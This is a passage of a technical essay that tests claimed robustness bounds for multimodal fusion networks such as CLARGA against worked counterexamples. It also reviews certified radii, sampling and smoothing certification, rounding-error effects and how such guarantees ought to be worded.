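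The same two embeddings now go through one graph layer, which has no layer normalisation and whose linear part leaves the message unchanged. With two modalities, each node has only one neighbour, so α is 1. The audio node becomes (0, 2.2) + (10, 0) = (10, 2.2), and the video node becomes (10, 0) + (0, 2.2), the same vector. If the mask (0, 0) replaces the audio, both nodes become (10, 0). The two nodes have equal scores with or without the audio, so the fusion weights stay at 0.5. The fused vector moves by 2.2, but the bound is only 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1. The proposition therefore fails even with fixed weights, because losing the audio also changes the fused vector through the video node.

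For step 3, the main paper claims that graph attention layers with fixed weights never increase a difference, and cites *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* (Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2021) as support. That paper covers networks that apply filters to a known, undirected graph, such as a communication network between robots, and has no attention layers. Each filter is a polynomial whose Lipschitz constant is its largest absolute value at the eigenvalues of the graph's connection matrix. Arghal and colleagues have to train the network under a constraint to keep that value below a chosen limit, and the limits multiply from layer to layer.

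Their formula also gives the Lipschitz constant of the layer in the example. Two nodes joined by a weight of 1 have eigenvalues 1 and −1. Adding the message to the embedding corresponds to the polynomial 1 + λ, which reaches 2 at λ = 1. The layer can therefore double the difference between two inputs, and three such layers can multiply it by eight.

The worst-case amplification grows with the number of modalities. The largest of Patapati's stock market datasets has 100 modalities, each the price history of one company. If the other 99 nodes all attend only to the same node, a change in that node reaches each of them at full size, and the combined change is √99, or about 10, times as long as the original. This is the worst case in a lemma by Dasoulas and colleagues about fixed attention weights, so a graph layer can amplify the loss of a modality even when its attention weights stay the same.

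Finally, the supplement's footnote describes residual steps and layer normalisation as non-expansive, but both can increase distances, as the previous section showed. A later part of the supplement contradicts the footnote on normalisation. With ε = 0.00001, the supplement's formula leaves the zero vector at zero but moves a zero-mean embedding of 256 numbers from a distance of 0.16 from it to a distance of 15.3.

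The proposition is true for a simpler model, in which each modality has its own encoder and no messages pass between modalities. No layer between the encoders and the fusion step can increase distances, and the fusion weights can't depend on the example. Each modality also needs its own mask, equal to its encoder's output for an all-zero input. Such a model fuses modalities by a static weighted sum, which CLARGA's learned attention was meant to improve on.

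### What holds when the model drops the lost modality

Patapati's conference slides show a different treatment of missing inputs. In their example, image, text and audio are present and a sensor is missing. In the fusion step, the sensor's score is minus infinity, so its weight is 0. The other weights are 0.306, 0.137 and 0.557. In the graph step, the image's message is 0.73 text and 0.27 audio, with nothing from the sensor. If the model skips the masked node in both steps, the learned mask can't influence the prediction, and a proposition about replacing an embedding with the mask describes a different model.

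For this treatment there is an exact result about the fusion step, and it takes two lines to derive. Let z′ be the fusion of the remaining embeddings after their weights have been rescaled to add up to 1. The remaining embeddings had a total weight of 1 − β_k before the loss, so the original fused vector was

z = β_k h_k + (1 − β_k) z′

Subtracting z′ from both sides gives

z − z′ = β_k (h_k − z′)

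The fused vector therefore moves by exactly β_k‖h_k − z′‖. Softmax rescales the weights automatically, as it did for the masked video in the opening section.

In the earlier counterexample, z′ is the video embedding (10, 0). The lost audio embedding (0, 2.2) is 10.24 away from it, so dropping the audio moves the fused vector by 0.90 × 10.24 = 9.22. This is twice as far as the vector moves when the audio is replaced with zeros, but the proposition's bound is still 1.98.

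The change in the fused vector depends on how far the lost embedding lies from the fusion of the rest, not on the size of the lost input. If audio and video both have the embedding (3, 4), losing either one changes nothing. The proposition implies that losing a silent recording changes nothing, because its input vector has length 0. But if the recording's embedding is (0, 0) and its weight is 0.5, dropping it moves the fused vector from (5, 0) to (10, 0).

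The identity covers only the fusion step. In the full CLARGA model, losing a modality also changes the remaining embeddings, because their messages no longer include it. The fused vector therefore moves by at most β_k‖h_k − z′‖ plus the distance between z′ and the fused vector the model computes without the input. A tester can measure both terms on examples where the input is present.

### How large the bound is

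Even where the bound is true, it can be vacuous, meaning too large to rule anything out. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image encoders, has 150,528 numbers. If their root-mean-square value is 0.5, the image vector has length 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. With L = 1 and a fusion weight of 0.5, the bound on how far the fused vector can move is about 97.

The vector cannot move as far as the bound allows. Layer normalisation without learned scaling gives each embedding a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at most 1, so an embedding of 256 numbers has a length of at most √256 = 16. A weighted average of such embeddings is no longer than 16 either, so two of these averages can differ by at most 32. The bound is three times this limit, which follows from the normalisation alone. Learned scaling would raise the limit, but doubling every entry would raise it only to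 64, which is still below the bound.

The bound falls below 32 on this image only if L times the fusion weight is less than 0.165. An encoder with L = 1, which is already a strong restriction, would meet that condition only if the image's weight were below 0.165. The identity gives a better bound without using L. No two averages of these embeddings are more than 32 apart, so dropping a modality with weight 0.5 moves the fused vector by at most 16 in the fusion step.

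The bound also depends on the size of the input, largely regardless of its content. Doubling the width and height of the same photo doubles its length as a vector, and so doubles the bound if L stays the same. The bound is therefore smaller for small inputs, such as those in AV-MNIST, the dataset on which Patapati tested missing inputs. *CentralNet* (Vielzeuf, Lechervy and colleagues, 2018) introduced this dataset, which pairs 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits with 112 by 112 spectrograms of spoken digits. At the same root-mean-square value of 0.5, their lengths are 14 and 56, and the bounds for L = 1 and equal weights are 7 and 28. The image bound becomes vacuous when L exceeds 4.6, and the audio bound when L exceeds 1.14.

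A bound of 97 cannot guarantee any prediction. Suppose the head is linear, with K = 1 and no bias terms. By the √2 rule from the opening section, the prediction is guaranteed not to change only if the margin exceeds 97 × √2, or about 137. But a fused vector of length 16 gives class scores whose margin is at most 16 × √2, or about 23.

The bound is also hard to use in practice, because when a camera fails, nobody knows the image it would have taken or the weight that image would have had. An engineer would have to assume the largest plausible image and a weight of 1, which doubles the 97 to 194.

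### The measured losses

Patapati trained the models on AV-MNIST and then removed one input at test time. These are accuracies in per cent, where guessing would get about 10:

| Model | Both inputs | Image only | Audio only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARGA | 77 | 62 | 48 |
| CLARGA with uniform attention | 77 | 60 | 45 |
| Multimodal Lego | 77 | 57 | 43 |
| CLARGA without the contrastive loss | 74 | 54 | 38 |
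| Average of the embeddings, no graph | 73 | 52 | 35 |

Multimodal Lego is an existing method that joins pretrained encoders through small adapters. CLARGA lost 15 points without the audio and 29 without the images, the smallest losses in the table. The paper's discussion mistakenly compares the 29-point loss with two variants' losses without audio, 21 and 17 points, and describes it as smaller. Without images, those variants lost 38 and 32 points.

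The proposition can't explain CLARGA's lead. Its proof treats the attention weights as constants, so the same bound applies to the variant with uniform attention, where those weights are constant.

The comparison with uniform attention has a further problem, because the two versions are the same network when a dataset has two modalities and both are present. Uniform attention gives each of a node's neighbours a weight of 1/(M − 1), where M is the number of modalities, so with two modalities the single neighbour has a weight of 1. Learned attention gives it the same weight, because softmax over one score is always 1. On AV-MNIST, which has two modalities, both versions do have the same accuracy of 77% with both inputs present. But on two other datasets with two modalities, one of film posters with plot summaries and the other of app screens, CLARGA scored 4 and 3 points higher than the uniform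 version with nothing missing. Those gaps must come from random differences between training runs or from a change that Patapati doesn't describe. The leads of 2 and 3 points on AV-MNIST with one input missing could have the same cause, or the two versions may handle the masked node differently. The results have no error bars that would help to decide.

The evidence for the contrastive loss is better. Removing it lowered performance by 3 points with both inputs, but by 8 with only the image and 10 with only the audio. The loss trains each individual embedding to resemble the fused vector, which plausibly prepares the model to work from one embedding.

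Patapati did not train unimodal baselines on AV-MNIST, so it is unclear how much of the 15 and 29 points a better model could recover. Vielzeuf and colleagues did, and got 72.8% from images alone and 86.1% from audio alone, while their six fusion methods scored between 93.7% and 95.0%. Their audio model alone was more accurate than CLARGA with both inputs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Vielzeuf and colleagues used a deeper audio encoder and the two papers name different sources for the spoken digits. Still, AV-MNIST audio can carry far more information than one would infer from the 48%.

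Nobody can compute the bound for these experiments, because Patapati reports no values for L, K or any fusion weight. The paper also doesn't report how far the fused vector moved when an input went missing. Anyone with the trained model could check step 4 of the proof without knowing L. For each test example, they would run the model with and without modality k's input, then compare how far the fused vector moved with β_k times the distance between modality k's final embeddings in the two runs. One example in which the fused vector moved further would refute that step for the trained model.

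## What a bound guarantees and how to word the claim

Even a corrected version of CLARGA's bound would only limit how far the fused vector moves. An engineer could not tell from it whether the predicted class changes, or whether that class was right to begin with. Researchers use "robustness guarantee" for four different statements:

| Statement | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
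| Limit on output change | An output change larger than L times the input change | Whether the predicted class changes |
| Certified radius | A different class for any input within that distance | Larger changes, and whether the class is right |
| Generalisation bound | With high probability, an average loss above the bound on new data from the same source | Any single prediction, and data from a different source |
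| Exact check of missing patterns | For each tested input, a change of class when that pattern occurs with that placeholder | Other inputs, other placeholders and partial damage |

QMF's theorem is a generalisation bound.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Information Bottleneck Fusion*, describe a network that outlines brain tumours from four kinds of MRI scan, fusing the scans one after another instead of all at once. They argue that sequential fusion lowers both the generalisation bound and the Lipschitz bound, and that the model therefore performs better when scans are missing. Neither bound supports that conclusion, because the first concerns an average over new patients and the second allows a large change in the output whenever a scan is far from its placeholder.

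Their experiments are better evidence, because they include a separate score for each of the 15 combinations of scans. For the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, the score is the overlap with a reference outline, out of 100. On one dataset, it is between 78.6 and 80.3 for the eight combinations that include the contrast-enhanced scan, and between 36.6 and 46.3 for the seven without it. The mean, 62.4, is at least 16 points away from every individual score.

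### Stable predictions can be wrong

A model that answers "neutral" to every clip has a Lipschitz constant of 0. No change to the input can alter its prediction, but the model is useless. To avoid rewarding such models, *Lipschitz Thinking* recommends certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) similarly calls a prediction "certifiably stable" if it cannot change and "certifiably robust" if it is also correct.

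Many certified answers can be wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certified a classifier on 500,000 test examples from a two-class physics dataset. The classifier was right on 71.9% of them. The method certified 76.8%, but only 59.1% were both certified and right. The other 17.6% were certified but wrong, and for these the certificate guarantees that small changes to the input will leave the answer wrong.

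### Deleting an input

The late-fusion example earlier had a certified radius of 1.2 when only the audio could change. Suppose a model has the same radius for a colour image of length 194, like the one used to test CLARGA's bound. Replacing that image with zeros moves the input by 194, about 160 times the radius. A change of length 1.2, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 numbers, changes each by 0.003. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The prediction may still stay the same when the camera is lost, but the radius does not guarantee it.

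When a fixed placeholder replaces missing modalities, each missing pattern turns a given test input into exactly one altered input. Three modalities have seven patterns, so if the model has no randomness at test time, seven runs show every output that missing modalities can produce for that input. The same approach works for some partial losses. For example, a window of 64 frames has 2,080 possible continuous gaps, and a computer can try them all. Bounds are useful when a computer cannot try every case, such as all of the about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets of those frames or every possible noise signal.

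The check applies only to inputs that the tester has in full, so claims about future inputs have to rely on statistics. If removing the video changes none of the predictions on 300 randomly chosen clips, the tester can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than 1% of predictions on clips from the same source. If it changed 1% of them, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 clips would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

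A tester can also combine the two methods by computing a radius around the altered input. In the late-fusion example, the audio margin was 2.0 and each weight was 0.5. Suppose there are two classes and replacing the video with a placeholder changes the video margin from 0.4 to −0.6. The fused margin is then 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the prediction survives the loss of the camera. The weighted audio constant is 1, so the prediction also survives any further change to the audio of length less than 0.7.

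### Arbitrary damage to one input

Clipping the embeddings gives a guarantee against damage of any size. The model shortens every embedding longer than R to length R. If the fusion weights are fixed and the branches exchange no information, damage to modality k changes only its own embedding, from h_k to h_k′, and

‖z − z′‖ = β_k ‖h_k − h_k′‖ ≤ 2Rβ_k

because neither embedding is longer than R. The encoder's Lipschitz constant doesn't matter, so the encoder can be any network at all.

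Suppose a linear classifier chooses between two classes, and clipping keeps each branch's margin between −1 and 1. The weights are 0.4 for text, 0.3 for sound and 0.3 for video, and the branch margins are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The fused margin is 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.81. The worst possible video lowers its branch margin to −1, which leaves 0.36 + 0.21 − 0.30 = 0.27, so no video can change the prediction. The worst possible text leaves 0.05, so no text can change it either.

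With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the worst text would leave −0.30 and the guarantee would fail. In general, the method can't protect against damage to an input with at least half the total weight, because the other inputs combined can never outweigh it.

The main loss of accuracy comes from keeping a modality's weight below one half. In sentiment analysis, text carries most of the information, so this limit can make the model worse on clean data. Fixed weights can also reduce accuracy. In the household-activity study by Mohamady and colleagues, a learned weighted sum of separate predictions did clearly worse than concatenation. Clipping may lower accuracy further, which a developer can measure by training the model with and without it.

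Dynamic weights break the guarantee because a damaged input can raise its own weight. Capping the weight restores the guarantee if each modality's score depends only on its own embedding. With the first set of weights, text and sound together have a margin of 0.57 / 0.7 = 0.81. If the video's weight is capped at 0.4, the worst video still leaves a positive margin of 0.6 × 0.81 − 0.4 = 0.09.

### Certification by random sampling

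Wang and colleagues certify predictions against arbitrary changes to a limited number of elements, such as video frames. Their method works with any model:

1. Draw a few elements at random from each modality and discard the rest.
2. Run the model on what is left.
3. Repeat this many times and return the most common answer.

An altered element can affect a vote only if the draw includes it. In one emotion-recognition test, each clip had 108 video frames and 79,380 audio samples, and each draw kept 5 frames and 1,000 samples. If an attacker alters 8 frames and 8 audio samples, a draw misses all 16 with probability 0.675 (video) × 0.904 (audio) = 0.61. No answer's share of the votes can then change by more than 0.39, so the prediction cannot change if it leads the runner-up by more than 0.78.

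The method guaranteed correct predictions on more than 40% of the test clips at this level. An older method, which draws from one pooled list of all the elements, guaranteed none.

With 10 altered elements in each modality, the guaranteed share fell to zero. The number of draws can explain this, since Wang and colleagues used only 100 per clip. The required lead rises to 0.93, but at their confidence level even a unanimous vote proves only that the top answer has a probability above about 0.915. More draws might well have certified some clips.

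The guarantee covers only 8 audio samples, less than half a millisecond of a 3.6-second clip. It does not cover a microphone that cuts out for a tenth of a second, or the loss of the camera. It also lowers accuracy, because the model must recognise an emotion from 5 frames and about 1% of the sound. The original models did badly on such sparse inputs, so Wang and colleagues retrained them on randomly thinned data.

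*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds noise instead of discarding elements. It applies this method to a safety filter that judges an image and its text together. For each example, the filter runs 10,000 times with Gaussian noise on the image and random replacements of text tokens (words or pieces of words). This gives a joint guarantee that covers up to a certain number of added tokens and image changes up to a certain distance.

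The guarantee has to be joint because changes that each stay within their own input's radius can together alter the prediction, as in the late-fusion example.

The size of the radius also depends on the threshold for the vote. For the image alone, it is

radius = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that the filter calls unsafe, τ is the share needed for an unsafe verdict, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a majority vote (τ = 0.5) gives a radius of 0.64. Delattre and colleagues use τ = 0.000046, which gives 2.6 from the same votes. A filter with this threshold blocks an input if about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks unsafe, so the radius means little without the rate of false alarms on harmless inputs.

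Noise reduces accuracy less when the attacker can only add tokens at the end of the text. With σ = 0.5 and a quarter of the exposed tokens replaced, the filter still detected 94.0% of the unsafe examples it had detected without noise. If the attacker could change any token, noise had to cover the whole text, and the share fell to 33.8%. Computing the joint guarantee took about 500 seconds per example, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

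Delattre and colleagues also tried the sampling method from *MMCert* on 100 memes that are harmful only when image and text are combined. When each draw kept half of the image and half of the text, the filter called 12% of the draws unsafe on average, and the method certified none of the memes. Discarding elements is a real weakness here, since a draw can easily lose the part of the image or text that makes the combination harmful. But the comparison is uneven. An average of 12% is far above 0.000046, so the method must have been held to a much stricter threshold, presumably one half.

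*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to models that write text. It sorts each response into a class, such as harmful or harmless, and the guarantee covers that class but not the wording of the response.

### Trying to refute a bound

A single pair of inputs that exceeds a bound refutes it, so small examples are a good first test. Liu and colleagues claim that the Lipschitz constant of sequential fusion is at most the product of the constants of all the encoders, fusion steps and the decoder. If two encoders each halve a number, a fusion step adds the results, and the decoder changes nothing, the claimed constant is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But raising one input by 1 raises the output by 0.5. The proof multiplies the two encoders' constants as if one encoder fed into the other.

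A computer can search for counterexamples to a bound claimed for a trained network. To test a Lipschitz constant, it adjusts pairs of inputs by gradient ascent to make the ratio of output change to input change as large as possible. Any ratio above the claimed constant refutes the claim. To test a certified radius, it looks for an input within that radius of the original that the network assigns to a different class.

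Failing to find an input change that flips the prediction doesn't prove that none exists, but a strong search shows how loose the bound may be. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Murray certified 46.1% of the test images at a radius of 0.141, using a check that ignores rounding. Attacks changed the prediction on at least 33.4%. The true share of stable predictions therefore lies between 46.1% and 66.6%, which leaves 20.5% of the images undecided.

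### Rounding error

Proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and a function returns its input. The inputs 1.0049 and 1.0051 become 1.00 and 1.01, so a difference of 0.0002 grows to 0.01. Moving the inputs closer together on either side of the rounding point can make the ratio of output difference to input difference arbitrarily large. The program therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, although the exact function has a constant of 1.

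*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples within certified radii. The attacks succeeded in more than half of attempts against random linear classifiers and in up to 15% against a neural network.

A certifier that has been proven correct can still issue false certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier with a machine-checked proof, which certified a share of handwritten digits only 1.72 percentage points lower than an unverified program did. It computes its bounds exactly, but the network it certifies still rounds its calculations. Murray found false certificates from it at radii of about 0.000002 and below, which are too small to matter in practice. A search over the test images at the standard radii found no false certificates for normally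 trained networks.

Murray then changed the digit classifier's weights to add a million to every value in the last hidden layer and cancel the addition in the next step. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, but with 32-bit numbers it introduces large rounding errors. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but the search found a counterexample for 24 of them. Anyone who certifies a network obtained from someone else therefore has to account for rounding.

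Murray requires a larger margin, increased by an amount that provably covers the rounding error. With 32-bit numbers, this lowered the certified share of digits only from 95.7% to 95.5%, but on CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measuring some of the errors with 64-bit numbers raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing. The method covers only plain layered networks with activations such as ReLU, so fused models with attention would need further theory.

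### A checklist and a model claim

A reader can judge a claimed guarantee if it states:

1. Which of the four kinds of guarantee it is.
2. Which inputs may change, whether they may change together, and how the claim measures distance, including the scale of the input values.
3. The constants, and whether they are proven upper bounds or estimates.
4. Which assumptions training enforced. Liu and colleagues assume that every component has a constant of at most 1 because spectral normalisation could achieve this, which is weaker than having applied it.
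5. The share of all test inputs that the method certified, and the share that were also correct. The average radii that Delattre and colleagues report cover 100 examples that at least one method could certify, so they don't provide this.
6. The arithmetic of the deployed model, and any search for counterexamples.
7. The accuracy for each missing pattern, with the placeholder and the unimodal baselines.

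By these rules, the *SAGG* paper's "mean certified radius" of 0.185 needs different wording. The average validation clip would tolerate a change of 0.185 in each input if the encoders' estimated Lipschitz constants were true upper bounds.

A complete claim for an invented sound-and-video classifier might read:

> The model adds the scores of separate sound and video networks, each with a fixed weight of 0.5. Training limited the spectral norm of every layer. The predicted class's score margin over any other class has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 in the sound network and 0.5 in the video network, and both are proven upper bounds. Input values run from 0 to 1. For 61% of the 1,000 test clips, no change with a Euclidean length of 0.5 or less, measured over both inputs together, alters the predicted class. For 54% of the clips, that class is also correct. The proof assumes exact arithmetic,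 but the model runs on 32-bit numbers. A gradient search within this distance found no counterexample. The guarantee does not cover a missing input. Accuracy is 78% with both inputs. When zeros replace the missing input, it is 66% with sound alone and 59% with video alone. Models trained on one input score 70% with sound and 61% with video. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points and applies to clips from the same source as the test set.
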